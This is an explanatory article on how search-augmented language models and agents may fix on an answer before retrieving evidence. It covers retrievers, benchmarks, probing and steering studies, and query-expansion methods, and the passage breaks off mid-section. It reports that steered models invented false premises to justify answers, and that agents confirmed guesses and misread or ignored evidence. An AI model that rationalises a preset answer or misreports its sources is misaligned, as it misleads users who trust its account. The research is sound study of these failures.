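# How retrieval-augmented question answering goes wrong when a model settles on an answer before it retrieves evidence

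## What does it mean for a retrieval system to answer before it retrieves?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model receives a question along with documents from a search step, and then answers. The name comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis et al., 2020), which joined a trained model to a searchable index of Wikipedia. The model contributes parametric knowledge, meaning whatever it can state from training alone, and the index contributes text it can consult.

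These two sources can disagree, and the parametric one comes first. Once a model has processed the question, it may favour an answer before any search returns a result. That answer can then influence what the model searches for, which pages it chooses and how it reads them, until the system repeats the answer it would have given without retrieval.

Suppose someone asks, "In what year did the Alder Bridge open?" In this invented example, builders completed the bridge in 1933, and it opened to traffic in 1934. A language model that has not retrieved any documents guesses 1933. This is a wrong-relation error. A relation is the link between a subject and a value, and the model has given the value for "completed in" when the question was about "opened in". Such errors are hard to catch because accurate pages about the bridge will also contain 1933.

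### From question to answer

The simplest RAG system runs each step once, in order. It turns the user's question into a query, often by leaving it unchanged. A retriever scores a collection of documents against the query and returns the few that score highest, and the language model writes an answer with those texts in its input. In *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, for example, Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020) split English Wikipedia into about 21 million passages of 100 words each, from which a retriever typically picks 20 to 100.

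Retrievers rank documents in two main ways. BM25, the standard keyword method, adds up a score for every query word that a document contains:

score(D, Q) = Σ idf(t) · tf / (tf + k₁ · (1 − b + b · length(D) / average length))

The sum runs over the words t in the query Q. tf counts how often t occurs in document D, and idf(t) is larger when fewer documents contain t. The textbook page *Okapi BM25* explains that k₁ controls how much repetition counts and b controls how strongly the formula corrects for long documents. For the bridge question, the rare word "Alder" contributes most of the score. A page that uses "inaugurated" instead of "open" gets no score for the query word "open".

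Dense retrieval compares vectors instead of words. In Karpukhin and colleagues' system, one neural network converts the query into a vector of 768 numbers, and a second network converts every passage in advance. The retriever returns the passages whose vectors have the largest dot product with the query's vector. The networks are trained on questions paired with passages that answer them, so that each question and its passage get similar vectors. A question about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings* can then match a passage about "the villain Sauron". On questions that people had typed into Google, the system's top 20 passages included one containing the answer for 78.4% of questions, compared with 59.1% for BM25. BM25 did better on SQuAD, whose annotators wrote their questions while looking at the passage and so reused its words.

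A search agent uses its retriever in a loop. According to *ITER* (2026), early RAG pipelines typically searched once per question, while later systems let the model search, examine the results and search again. Liu and Zhu (2026) define this loop formally in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*. At each step the model produces reasoning and an action, both based on the question and all earlier reasoning, actions and results. An action is a search, a visit to one full document, or a final answer that ends the run. The six agents they tested made a median of 14 to 33 searches per question.

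Because each step depends on this history, an early guess can affect later steps. If the model writes "probably 1933" in its first line of reasoning, that line remains in the input at later steps, alongside the search results.

Commercial products offer both designs. OpenAI's documentation describes a fast mode in which a non-reasoning model passes the user's query to the search tool without planning, and an agentic mode in which a reasoning model analyses results and decides whether to keep searching.

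### Three test sets

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions, each with a single indisputable answer. Question writers had to ask "what year" or "what date" instead of "when", and about a third of the answers are dates.

BrowseComp has 1,266 hard questions for agents that browse the live web, with short answers that are easy to grade. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), BrowseComp's makers picked an object, such as a person or a place, and then chose properties that together identify it.

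*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) kept 830 of those questions and replaced the live web with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents. For each question, human annotators labelled the documents that contain evidence and, among these, the "gold" documents that state or imply the answer.

With the collection fixed, researchers can change one component and measure the effect. Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026) did this for the retriever in *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini*. Using GPT-5, Chen and colleagues' agent scored 58.3% with BM25 and 73.0% with a dense retriever. Hsu and colleagues' agent, which used BM25 tuned for long documents and could page far down the ranking, scored 74.6% with GPT-5 and 83.1% with the newer GPT-5.5. Keyword ranking methods such as BM25 therefore remain in serious use, so the exact wording of a query still matters.

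### First-pass answer, closed-book answer, anchoring

The first-pass answer is the one a model favours before it has any retrieved evidence. The model may not state this answer, so researchers usually substitute the closed-book answer, which the model gives without search tools or documents. *Think Big, Search Small* (2026) reports a closed-book test on 3,869 benchmark questions. A DeepSeek model matched the reference answer exactly on 36.65% of them, and Qwen3-32B on 18.58%. For studying anchoring, the wrong closed-book answers matter at least as much as the correct ones, because they show which mistake the model would carry into a search.

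The answer a model gives without a search tool is an imperfect stand-in for the one it settles on before retrieving. A model may abstain when it has no documents and still lean towards an answer, such as 1933. It may also answer differently on a second try. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) describes gauging how settled an answer is by asking the same question 100 times and counting how often the most frequent answer appears. A model that gives 1933 in 95 runs out of 100 has a much more settled first-pass answer than one whose guesses scatter across the decade. Removing the search tool also changes the task, and repetition cannot correct for this. A model told to answer from memory may produce a guess that it would not have formed with the tool available.

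Anchoring is the causal effect of the first-pass answer on later queries, on how the model reads the evidence and on the final answer. Showing it requires some reason to think that the query or the final answer would have been different if the model had started from another guess, or from none. A match between the closed-book answer and the final answer is not enough, because a model that weighs the evidence fairly would also keep a correct guess.

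Xiao and Yu (2026) use "anchoring" in a different sense in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, to mean a shift in answers caused by the order of search results. They placed a document supporting a wrong candidate (any specific answer under consideration) either before or after one supporting the right candidate on the same results page. "Result-order effect" is a safer name for the shift they measured. Their questions concern fictional people and events, so the models had little to remember and the order of the results caused the shift.

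### Where a guess can act

An answer the model has already settled on can first affect retrieval when the model decides whether to search. According to Microsoft's documentation for its web search tool, the model decides whether to call the tool, and according to Anthropic's documentation, Claude decides when to search. If the model answers the bridge question without searching, it gives the user 1933 without checking that date against any document.

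If the model does search, it may include its guess in the query. A search for "Alder Bridge 1933" looks for different pages than a search for "Alder Bridge opening year". *AgentIR* (2026) points out that a conventional retriever receives only the query, not the model's reasoning. A guess therefore affects the search's ranking directly only when it is in the query.

A retriever can rank passages containing a familiar answer higher even when the query names no answer. Dense retrievers are built on language models, which encode knowledge from their training. Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026), in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, found that the more strongly a retriever's underlying model favours one answer over another, the more the retriever's scores favour passages containing that answer. This underlying model need not share its training with the model that writes the answer,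 though both may happen to favour the same one.

The agent next chooses which pages to open. It usually sees short excerpts first and leaves many of the search results unopened. In Hsu and colleagues' best run, searches returned 94.7% of the evidence documents somewhere in their long rankings, but the agent displayed excerpts from only 73.6% and opened or cited 58.9%. An agent with 1933 in mind might open the page whose excerpt mentions that year and skip the newspaper report of the opening ceremony.

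A model can open the right page and still answer incorrectly, and Xiao and Yu's results separate this failure from not opening the page at all. In trials where the misleading document came first, they counted a model as adopting the wrong candidate if its answer was incorrect and contained that candidate's name. Claude Opus 5 never did so in the 58 trials where it opened the correct document, but did in 43% of the 142 trials where it left that document closed. MiniMax M2.5 adopted the wrong candidate in 66% of 181 trials even after opening the correct document. Because the pressure in these trials came from result order, they don't directly test first-pass answers. They do show that making a model open the correct document would help Claude Opus 5 a great deal but MiniMax M2.5 very little.

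The final answer, which includes the decision to stop, comes last. The agent may stop at the first page that mentions 1933, or it may extract 1934 correctly, note it in its reasoning, and still answer 1933.

### Wrong answers with other causes

A user cannot tell from the answer "1933" how the system produced it. Three other processes can produce the same answer, and each needs a different fix.

If the collection contains no document that gives the opening date, no search could have helped, and the system should abstain. This case is easy to confuse with what Liu and Zhu call a retrieval gap, in which an agent answers wrongly, or not at all, and never retrieved a gold document. (In their utilization gap, the agent did retrieve one and still failed.) On BrowseComp-Plus the gold documents exist by construction, so a retrieval gap there means that the agent missed them. Retrieval gaps made up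 between 51.6% and 64.1% of the failures of five of the six agents. All six used the same retriever, yet the average share of gold documents they found ranged from 52.0% to 78.7%. Liu and Zhu attribute this spread to the queries. Some of the poor queries may have followed from a wrong early guess, but others may just have been vague, and the count of retrieval gaps does not distinguish between the two.

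The wrong answer may also come from the user, who might ask, "The Alder Bridge opened in 1933, didn't it?" A model that agrees may be deferring to the user, and may have had no answer of its own beforehand. Xiao and Yu compared runs in which the user proposed a wrong hypothesis with runs in which no one proposed any. The wrong hypothesis lowered accuracy by 43.5 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Luna and did not lower it for Claude Opus 5. These results measure susceptibility to suggestion, and a model could resist other people's guesses but still stick to its own.

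The third route is misreading. A page states that workers finished the bridge in 1933 and that the first cars crossed in 1934, and the model picks the wrong year without having favored either one beforehand. People also misread sources. When Wei and colleagues had a new annotator answer 1,000 SimpleQA questions as a check, six of the answers contradicted the source the annotator had cited. A model can misread the question as well. Liu and Zhu describe an agent that had to identify a US state from a set of clues and name its official bird. It misread a clue about a border as allowing a foreign answer, settled on Uttarakhand in India, explained away the remaining clues and reported the Himalayan monal. The correct answer was Idaho's mountain bluebird. The agent did hold on to an early answer, but that answer came from a misread clue rather than from training.

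Misreading is the hardest of the three to tell from anchoring, because a model can make the same mistake before and after retrieval. Completion and opening are close in time and often appear in the same sentence, so a model may confuse them when answering from memory and then independently confuse them again when reading the page. Its closed-book and final answers would both be 1933, even though the first didn't cause the second. If the model had guessed 1920 or abstained in a closed-book test, its final answer of 1933 couldn't have come from that guess. When the two answers match, an experimenter has to keep the page the same and vary the guess to tell whether the guess affects the final answer.

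## Do models hold an answer before they search, and do they search to confirm it?

As a language model processes text, its layers compute long lists of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or part of a word). Sometimes an experimenter can read the model's final answer from these numbers before the model has written any reasoning. The experimenter can then alter the numbers to change the model's guess without changing the input text.

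### Reading an answer before the reasoning

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five open models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a statement about history contains an anachronism, whether a social interaction is acceptable, whether a sentence about sports is plausible, and whether a conclusion follows from its premises. Every prompt ended by asking the model to think step by step. The researchers recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model began its response.

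They averaged the activations over the training questions that the model went on to answer with yes, did the same for no, and subtracted:

w = μ(yes) − μ(no)

The result, w, is a direction in activation space. The more closely a new question's activations align with w, the more the model leans towards yes before it starts to reason. The researchers measured how well this lean predicts the model's eventual answer using the AUC, which is the probability that a random question the model answers yes scores higher than a random question it answers no. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

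The AUC was at least 0.988 for every model on anachronisms and social judgements, between 0.81 and 0.96 on sports, and between 0.69 and 0.88 on logical deduction. Written reasoning helped most on logical deduction, where it raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65.4% to 89.6%. On anachronisms, it raised the same model's accuracy only from 87.4% to 87.8%. Models seem to hold an early answer mainly on tasks where they need little written reasoning.

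An answer may be readable without influencing what the model finally writes. To check, Cox and colleagues added a multiple of w to the activations at each token as the model wrote, pushing it towards yes on questions it had correctly answered no, and vice versa. This technique, known as steering, often flipped the answer. Pushes of the same size in random directions at right angles to w also flipped some answers, but the flip rate levelled off at around half, as it would if the pushes had simply reduced the model to guessing. Steering along w flipped more answers than the random pushes for every model and task.

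After its answer flipped, a model sometimes invented a premise to support the new answer. One model, pushed towards "plausible", wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. At other times the model stated correct premises but drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them. A search agent that reasoned the same way could misreport a page, or report it accurately and then give an answer the page doesn't support.

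The steering results have two limitations. The researchers steered every token the model wrote, including the answer itself, so part of the effect may come from directly making the answer word more likely. In the one reasoning model they tested (a model trained to deliberate at length), they could partly decode the answer but had little success changing it.

A model can evidently hold an answer early and still give it up when the text in front of it points elsewhere. When Cox and colleagues replaced a model's reasoning with a version containing a mistake, every model changed its answer on more than half of the anachronism questions they tested, even though the early answer had been almost perfectly readable on those questions.

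### One stubborn error and one gradual calculation

Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, asked whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The answer is to drive, since the car has to be there. Qwen3-8B answered 210 times, under five system prompts, with and without extended thinking. It recommended walking 194 times and driving 10 times, and made no clear recommendation in the other six runs, so 95% of its clear recommendations were wrong.

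Extended thinking barely helped. Nine of the ten correct answers came from runs with thinking, but the model still recommended walking in 85% to 100% of the sampled runs under every system prompt. Thinking had looked more useful in an earlier version of the experiment, where Jo capped each response at 1,024 tokens. That cap cut off many runs mid-thought and left no answer to score. The apparent benefit disappeared with a cap of 4,096 tokens.

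A model could give the same wrong answer every time without having decided on it in advance, if it failed each time to consider where the car is. Jo therefore also examined the model's activations with an "activation oracle", a second language model trained to answer questions about the first model's activations. Just before the model stated its recommendation, the oracle's answer was "walk" in 15 of 22 runs (68%), compared with 17% of readings on unrelated text. The answer was also "walk" in five of the six runs that went on to recommend driving. This part of the study is preliminary. In a check where the answer was already visible, the oracle was right in 2 of 16 runs when asked an open question and in 11 of 16 when the question named both options. The 95% figure is limited too, because it comes from one model on one question.

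Small models working through arithmetic behave quite differently. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, had two Qwen 2.5 models solve 200 grade-school word problems, interrupting each solution after every step to ask for a final answer. The 3-billion-parameter model was right 1.5% of the time before its first step, 2% after one step, 14% after two, 27% after three, and 56% with the full solution. After one step, it had the right answer to only 3.5% of the problems it eventually solved, and the 7-billion-parameter model had the right answer to 4.1% of those it eventually solved.

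That measure counts only correct answers, so a model that started with a wrong answer and later corrected it would look the same as one that started with none. Still, the steady climb does not fit well with the idea that models generally decide first and reason afterwards. Working step by step also does not protect a model from answers it reads. In 63% of trials, the smaller model followed a wrong answer planted at the end of correct reasoning.

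These results fit together if early answers depend on the kind of question. A model has to calculate the answer to a word problem, but it can recognise an anachronism or recall a date, such as the year the Alder Bridge opened, in one step. Models should therefore be likely to form early answers to short-form factual questions. This is an extrapolation, because Cox and colleagues decoded a choice between yes and no, which is much simpler than decoding one year out of hundreds.

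The models in these tests had no search tool and no documents to consult, so finding out whether an early answer affects a search requires studies of search agents.

### Taking the documents away

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports three tests designed to distinguish agents that search for answers from agents that use the web to verify answers they already hold. In the simplest, a closed-book test, six models made four attempts at each question from four benchmarks. A question counted as correct if any attempt was right (pass@4). Scores on BrowseComp ranged from 20.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 44.5% for MiniMax M2.5. The average across all four benchmarks was 38.9%.

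These scores are high for questions that people wrote to require long searches, but pass@4 is a generous measure. A model that gives the right answer in one attempt out of ten will pass 34% of the time (1 − 0.9⁴), even if most of its other attempts give the same wrong answer. The 44.5% therefore measures how often at least one of a model's four guesses is right, which is higher than how often its first-pass answer is right.

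Search helped some models much more than others, adding 49.4 points to DeepSeek-V4-Pro's BrowseComp score and 28.5 to MiniMax M2.5's. A benchmark score with search on therefore reflects both what a model can answer from memory and what it can find.

The researchers then took BrowseComp-Plus, which has a fixed document collection, and deleted every document that annotators had labelled as evidence. Agents could still search, but the results contained only irrelevant documents and "hard negatives", which look relevant but don't support the answer. The average score fell from 26.1% closed-book to 6.2%. It would have stayed near the closed-book level if agents had ignored their searches and repeated what they remembered.

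| Model | Closed-book, pass@4 (%) | Search with evidence removed, pass@4 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5 | 8.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5 | 2.3 |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3 | 9.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5 | 7.0 |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3 | 7.4 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7 | 2.8 |

*LiveBrowseComp* interprets this as a sign that agents use search mainly to confirm their own hypotheses, and calls the problem "Intrinsic Knowledge Dependence". This interpretation has some merit, because the agents seem to treat a lack of support as a reason to abandon an answer, which suggests that they were looking for support.

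But an agent that drops a guess when nothing confirms it is not stubbornly anchored. It is closer to the reverse. The paper argues that a robust agent should hold on to a plausible answer when a search turns up nothing useful, and whether that is right depends on how much the agent should have expected to find. Let p be the chance that the guess is right, s the chance that searching would find support for a right guess, and f the chance that it would find apparent support for a wrong one. After a search that finds no support, the chance that the guess is right is

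p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Suppose, for illustration, that an agent's initial answer has a 50% chance of being right (p = 0.5), and that a search finds support for it 80% of the time if it is right (s = 0.8) and 10% of the time if it is wrong (f = 0.1). If the search finds no support, the chance that the answer is right falls from 50% to 18%. An agent that doesn't know someone has removed the supporting documents therefore has good reason to doubt its answer. It may still go wrong by adopting a worse answer from a hard negative, and the scores alone don't distinguish that from giving no answer.

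The blocked-evidence test also measures only what happens to correct guesses, because an agent that starts with a wrong guess scores zero whether it keeps the guess or drops it. For the bridge question, the equivalent test would remove every page that mentions 1934 and check whether an agent that had correctly guessed 1934 abandoned that answer. The test cannot show how often an agent keeps a wrong guess when a page with the right answer is available.

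### Where the queries come from

The third test, also on BrowseComp-Plus, examined the models' search queries. The researchers traced whether each query's key information had first appeared in the model's own reasoning (model-originated) or in a search result (retrieval-originated). For every model, more than half of the queries were model-originated, and the share rose above 60% in later rounds.

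A query can draw on the model's own knowledge without favouring a particular answer. Suppose an agent is looking for the year Alder Bridge opened. If it searches for "Alder Bridge 1933", it has put its guess into the query. If it searches for "Alder Bridge ribbon-cutting newspaper report", it has used what it knows about how towns open bridges, without naming a year. Both queries would count as model-originated, but only the first favours pages that contain the guess. The first query of a run can't draw on search results anyway, because there are none yet.

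The rise in later rounds is also ambiguous, because an agent that sticks to one guess and an agent that replaces a failed guess with another will both keep writing queries from their own reasoning. Checking whether the guess stays the same from query to query would distinguish them.

The researchers also measured how often agents used documents that supported the answer after retrieving them. They counted a document as used if its evidence appeared in the model's reasoning or final answer within the next three rounds. The rate was 32.2% for DeepSeek v3.2, 31.5% for Kimi-K2.5, 30.8% for MiniMax M2.5 and 24.7% for GLM-5.1. This is the more worrying result, because the agents had the evidence. But it does not show that they neglected it because they had already guessed an answer. A long search often returns the same document repeatedly, and an agent that has already absorbed it has no reason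 to mention it again. The agent may also have missed the document among many others, or failed to see its relevance to the question.

### Questions that memory cannot answer

If memory helps agents on old benchmarks, questions about very recent events should show what they can do without it. *LiveBrowseComp* introduces a benchmark of 335 such questions. Each depends on at least one fact published in the 90 days before the researchers built the set, from sources such as earthquake records, sports results and software vulnerability listings. The researchers left out widely reported events and discarded any question that any of three annotators could solve within 30 minutes.

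Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With search, the eleven models scored between 28.0% (MiniMax M2.5) and 43.2% (GPT 5.4), averaged over four attempts. The same models had scored between 51.4% and 77.3% on BrowseComp. The paper reports a typical drop of roughly 25 to 40 points, but its own scores show drops from 13.8 points for DeepSeek v3.2 to 35.8 for Seed 2.0. The ranking also changed. DeepSeek v3.2, the lowest-scoring of the eleven on BrowseComp, outscored five of them on the new questions.

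To check that the new questions weren't harder, the researchers had a separate group of people attempt both sets with web search alone, spending at least two hours on a question before giving up. They solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones. The agents' behaviour differed between the two sets in a way that fits the memory explanation. On BrowseComp, the agents finished a cluster of questions in very few turns, as one would expect if they already suspected the answer and needed only a quick check. This cluster largely disappeared on the new questions.

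Memory therefore helped on the old benchmark, probably often through guesses that the agent then confirmed. The size of each model's drop is weaker evidence for such guessing. MiniMax M2.5 had by far the highest closed-book score on BrowseComp, so it should have fallen furthest if remembered answers explained most of the difference. But it fell by 32.4 points, while GLM 5.1, with about half the closed-book score, fell by 34.1. Parametric knowledge also supplies names, vocabulary and likely places to look, and an agent loses these on unfamiliar topics even when it had no candidate answer in mind.

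More importantly for anchoring, the drop comes from losing correct guesses. A benchmark on which agents have almost no correct guesses shows how useful those guesses were, but doesn't measure how much harm wrong guesses do.

### Guess and verify

Tang, Fang and colleagues (2026) noticed the same habit in *SciExplore*, which tested models and agents on 103 research tasks written by experts, including 39 that involve finding an entry in a scientific database. Questions with more hops, meaning more linked look-ups, were not consistently harder for the models, although the researchers had expected them to be. They suggest this is because people narrow down a database with filters, while agents often guess the target from memory and then query mainly to confirm or refute the guess. An agent that starts with a guess at the target doesn't need to work through each look-up, so the number of hops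 matters less.

Tang and colleagues also suggest that search can make matters worse by amplifying this "hypothesis-first reasoning". On the 39 database tasks, GPT-5.1 answered seven correctly without search (17.95%) and six with it (15.38%). DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from eight to seven. A difference of one task is far too small to show that search did harm. On 32 other tasks, which involved identifying a paper from a vague description, GPT-5.1 answered three correctly without search and eleven with it.

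*KARL* (2026), a Databricks paper on training search agents, tries to count such behaviours. It sorts runs on 230 BrowseComp-Plus questions into six types, with two runs per question for each of three models. In "Explore then Verify", the agent searches broadly, proposes an answer and then makes at least two searches to check it. In "Confidently Wrong Early", the agent proposes an incorrect answer in the first half of the run, with at least medium confidence, and never changes it. This second type is close to the behaviour we would expect from a model anchored on an early answer.

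Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the agent Databricks trained mostly followed a different pattern, "Explore then Commit", in which the agent searches broadly and then answers without an explicit check. The sorting of runs into patterns agreed with human labels only about 75% of the time. It also relied on answers the agent wrote in its reasoning, so a run could count as exploration even if the model had favoured an answer from the start without mentioning it.

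A model can run a confirming search on a candidate it found in a document, as well as on one it guessed from memory. In one run that *KARL* describes, the agent had to identify an author from clues that included two kinds of animal-watching as hobbies. It first searched for the clues without naming anyone, and one of the results mentioned Fran Manushkin. It then ran a clearly confirming query, "Fran Manushkin hobbies bird watching cat watching 2017". Manushkin was the correct answer.

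*FALCA* (2026) makes the stronger claim that search agents repeatedly look for evidence to support an early candidate answer and rarely try to falsify it. According to the paper, unsupported claims then build up in the agent's context and steer later searches towards the same mistake. The paper uses this loop to motivate a new training method. The account is clear and plausible, but it doesn't measure how often agents get caught in the loop.

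### Evidence never found and evidence not used

Liu and Zhu's comparison of six agents offers a way to test how many failures could come from early guesses. In every agent except Kimi K2.6, retrieval gaps, where the agent found no gold document, outnumbered utilization gaps, where it found one but still did not answer correctly. Utilization gaps made up 52.0% of Kimi K2.6's failures.

Liu and Zhu divide retrieval gaps further. In a directional gap, the agent never reaches any document labelled as evidence. In a last-hop gap, it finds some of the evidence but not the gold documents. Directional gaps made up 55% to 67% of each agent's retrieval gaps. For Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which had the largest share, Liu and Zhu recommend breaking the agent's attachment to its initial hypothesis. But a directional gap can come from a vague query as well as from a wrong guess.

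The utilization gap also has mixed causes. About a fifth of Kimi K2.6's wrong answers differed from the gold answer mainly in format or punctuation. GPT-4o answered 12.5% of the questions incorrectly even when it was given the evidence documents directly, with no search and no earlier guesses in its context. Some questions are hard to answer even with the right documents, and an agent can fail on those without any anchoring.

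Wrong runs were on average 1.9 to 2.9 times as long as correct ones, and most of the extra searching brought in no new evidence. An agent that searched for its guess and stopped when it found something that seemed to fit would produce short wrong runs. Some of these agents may have been pursuing a bad hypothesis for a long time, but on the whole they were failing to find an answer rather than settling for one too quickly.

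Liu and Zhu also found that GLM 5.1 tended to anchor on a candidate and verify it, while Kimi K2.6 jumped to a new angle on 70% of its moves from one query to the next. GLM 5.1 was more accurate overall, at 74.1% against 69.2%. It succeeded on 109 questions where Kimi K2.6 failed, and the reverse happened on 68. Across all six agents, how often an agent jumped to a new angle did not predict its accuracy once Liu and Zhu compared agents on the same question.

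One of these questions required the agent to identify the author of a 2020 article. GLM 5.1 established who had interviewed the author, worked back to the name and finished in 19 search turns. Kimi K2.6 kept guessing at other details, including a video game and a life skill, and used 90 turns without finding the author. On the state-bird question, GLM 5.1 settled on Uttarakhand, while Kimi K2.6 tried one US state after another until it reached Idaho. The two agents made almost the same number of searches, 38 and 37. Anchoring on a candidate worked when the candidate was right and the agent could check it, and failed when the candidate came from a misread clue.

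Finding the gold evidence mattered far more. On the 366 questions where some agents retrieved a gold document and others did not, those that did answered correctly 73.8% of the time, and those that did not, 2.2%. The second figure can be this low even though some of the same models score more than 20% closed-book, because an agent that remembers the answer can search for it and will often bring up the gold document. Its success then counts as a success of retrieval. Liu and Zhu acknowledge that their data can't separate skill at writing queries from queries that draw on prior knowledge. Both the 2.2% and the blocked-evidence test indicate that agents with a search tool rarely get an answer right from memory alone when they find nothing to support it.

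### Settling early without being right

An agent might also settle on an answer partway through a search, and it would be useful to detect this from the inside. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, propose a measure that they call representational commitment. They run an agent several times on the same question and record its activations at the same step of each run. They then compare every pair of runs:

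similarity = average of cos(hᵢ, hⱼ) over all pairs of runs i and j

Here hᵢ is the list of activations from run i, and the cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. High similarity means the runs' internal states are much the same.

Llama-3.1-70B answered 100 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions draw on more than one document, ten times each. The more similar a question's runs were at the fourth step, the less their lengths varied (a correlation of −0.35). The same pattern held in two other models and was stronger on a second benchmark. There was no such relationship at the first two steps. If similarity between runs captures a commitment, that commitment forms after the agent has begun to retrieve documents.

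Much of the relationship arises because runs that retrieve the same documents end up in similar states and then behave alike. The overlap in retrieved text predicted the variation in run length better than the activations did (−0.63), and once the researchers controlled for this overlap, the activations added nothing significant. The relationship was absent on the harder half of the questions.

The measure detects stability but does not reliably indicate whether the agent is right. Average similarity was 0.903 for the 62 questions that the agent usually answered correctly, and 0.932 for 21 questions on which it kept giving the same wrong answer. The two groups overlapped, and the difference was not statistically significant. When Mehta and Datta added an instruction to commit to a strategy, run lengths varied 28% less than with a neutral instruction of equal length, but accuracy did not improve.

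### When confidence prevents the search

In the extreme case, the system is so confident in its answer that it never searches. *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026) describes a possible example. Hours after the United States captured Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, *Wired* asked ChatGPT about the capture, and ChatGPT replied that it hadn't happened. Two days later, researchers at Columbia's Tow Center for Digital Journalism asked ChatGPT the same question, and this time it searched the web and answered correctly.

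OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in between, so CJR infers that the system was inconsistent about when to search. The system may have classed its training data as sufficient for a question that needed fresh information. Other reasons are possible, since the companies don't disclose how their systems decide when to search. Perplexity's chatbot also denied the capture, and a company spokesperson told *Wired* that the system had flagged the question as likely fraud and so used less computing power on it.

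There is some evidence that a model can decide whether to use a tool before it starts reasoning. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on the activations of two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. Before either model had written any reasoning, the classifier could predict whether the model would call a tool, with an AUC above 0.9 on both benchmarks. Steering the activations along the corresponding direction, at the strongest setting and with thinking switched on, reversed between 11% and 79% of the decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and whether the steering pushed toward or away from a tool call. Steering along an unrelated direction reversed none.

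When steering reversed a decision, the models often gave reasons for the new one. In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" when the only available tool was a volume control. Qwen3-4B explained that it couldn't play music, but when steered, it justified setting the volume to 100. Esakkiraja and colleagues tested general-purpose tools and did not vary how confident a model was in a remembered answer. The corresponding experiment for a search tool would strengthen or weaken the model's belief that the Alder Bridge opened in 1933 and count how often it decided to look up the date.

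## How does a guess change the search query?

A model's guess can enter the search query because the system is designed that way or because the model tends to put it there. HyDE (2022) and Query2doc (2023) include the guess by design. A language model writes a short passage that answers the question, and the system searches for real documents that resemble it. The passage may be wrong, but it is meant to supply words and phrasing that the question lacks and a useful document probably contains.

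### Searching with an invented answer

Gao, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Precise Zero-Shot Dense Retrieval without Relevance Labels*, introduced HyDE (Hypothetical Document Embeddings) for dense retrievers that have had no training on human relevance judgements. They instruct a language model to write a paragraph that answers the question. For the bridge question, it might write, "The Alder Bridge opened to traffic in 1933, and local officials attended the ceremony." The encoder that turned the document collection into vectors then does the same with this passage, and the system averages the result with the vector of the question:

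v = [f(d₁) + f(d₂) + … + f(d_N) + f(q)] / (N + 1)

Here f is the encoder, q is the question, and d₁ to d_N are N invented passages. The retriever searches with v instead of the question's own vector.

The invented passage moves the query towards documents about bridges opening, which is useful, but it may also move the query towards documents that mention 1933. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the passages can contain false details, and they expect the encoder to lose those details when it compresses a passage into a single vector. Their benchmark scores can't show whether the encoder loses a wrong year, because the scores measure how well the system ranks relevant documents overall.

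Averaging over several passages helps only if the guess varies among them. If half the passages give 1933 and half give 1934, the average doesn't favour either year much, but if they all wrongly give 1933, the average keeps the error.

On a 2019 set of web-search queries, HyDE raised the score of its retriever, Contriever, from 44.5 to 61.3 when a version of GPT-3 wrote the passages, but only to 48.9 when a much smaller model wrote them. The score is nDCG@10, given here on a scale of 0 to 100, and it is higher when the most relevant documents are near the top of the first ten results. Gao and colleagues also tried a version of Contriever that had already been trained on human relevance judgements. GPT-3's passages raised its score from 62.1 to 67.4, but the smaller model's passages lowered it slightly, to 60.2.

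Wang, Yang and Wei (2023), in *Query2doc*, kept the question and the invented passage as text. For BM25, the new query is

q⁺ = concat(q × n, d′)

where d′ is the invented passage and q × n means n copies of the question. The copies are there because the passage is much longer than the question and would otherwise outweigh it. Wang and colleagues set n to 5. On the same 2019 queries, BM25's score rose from 51.2 to 66.2. The invented passage without the question scored 48.7, which is worse than the question alone.

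BM25 adds a word's score once for every time the word occurs in the query. "Alder" therefore counts at least five times, and "1933" counts as often as it appears in the passage. The question's words contribute most of the score, but they do little to separate one page about the bridge from another. If two pages match those words equally well, the page that contains "1933" ranks higher. A newspaper report of the 1934 ceremony that never mentions 1933 could therefore drop in the ranking.

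One of Wang and colleagues' examples contains a wrong-relation error. The query was "who sings monk theme song", about the television series *Monk*. The model's passage correctly named Randy Newman, but it added that the series had used the song since it premiered in 2002. The song became the theme in the second season, in 2003, so the model had given the year of the premiere instead. The mistake did little harm because the user wanted the singer. If the user had asked when the song became the theme, the wrong year would have gone into the query.

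### Do wrong guesses make the search worse?

The gains from HyDE and Query2doc could come from the form of the invented passage or from the facts in it. If they come from the facts, the methods work mainly when the model already knows the answer.

Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?*, tested this on fact-checking, where a system receives a claim, retrieves evidence and decides whether the evidence supports the claim. They used three datasets with different sources of evidence: FEVER (Wikipedia), SciFact (scientific abstracts) and AVeriTeC (the web). Seven language models wrote the passages.

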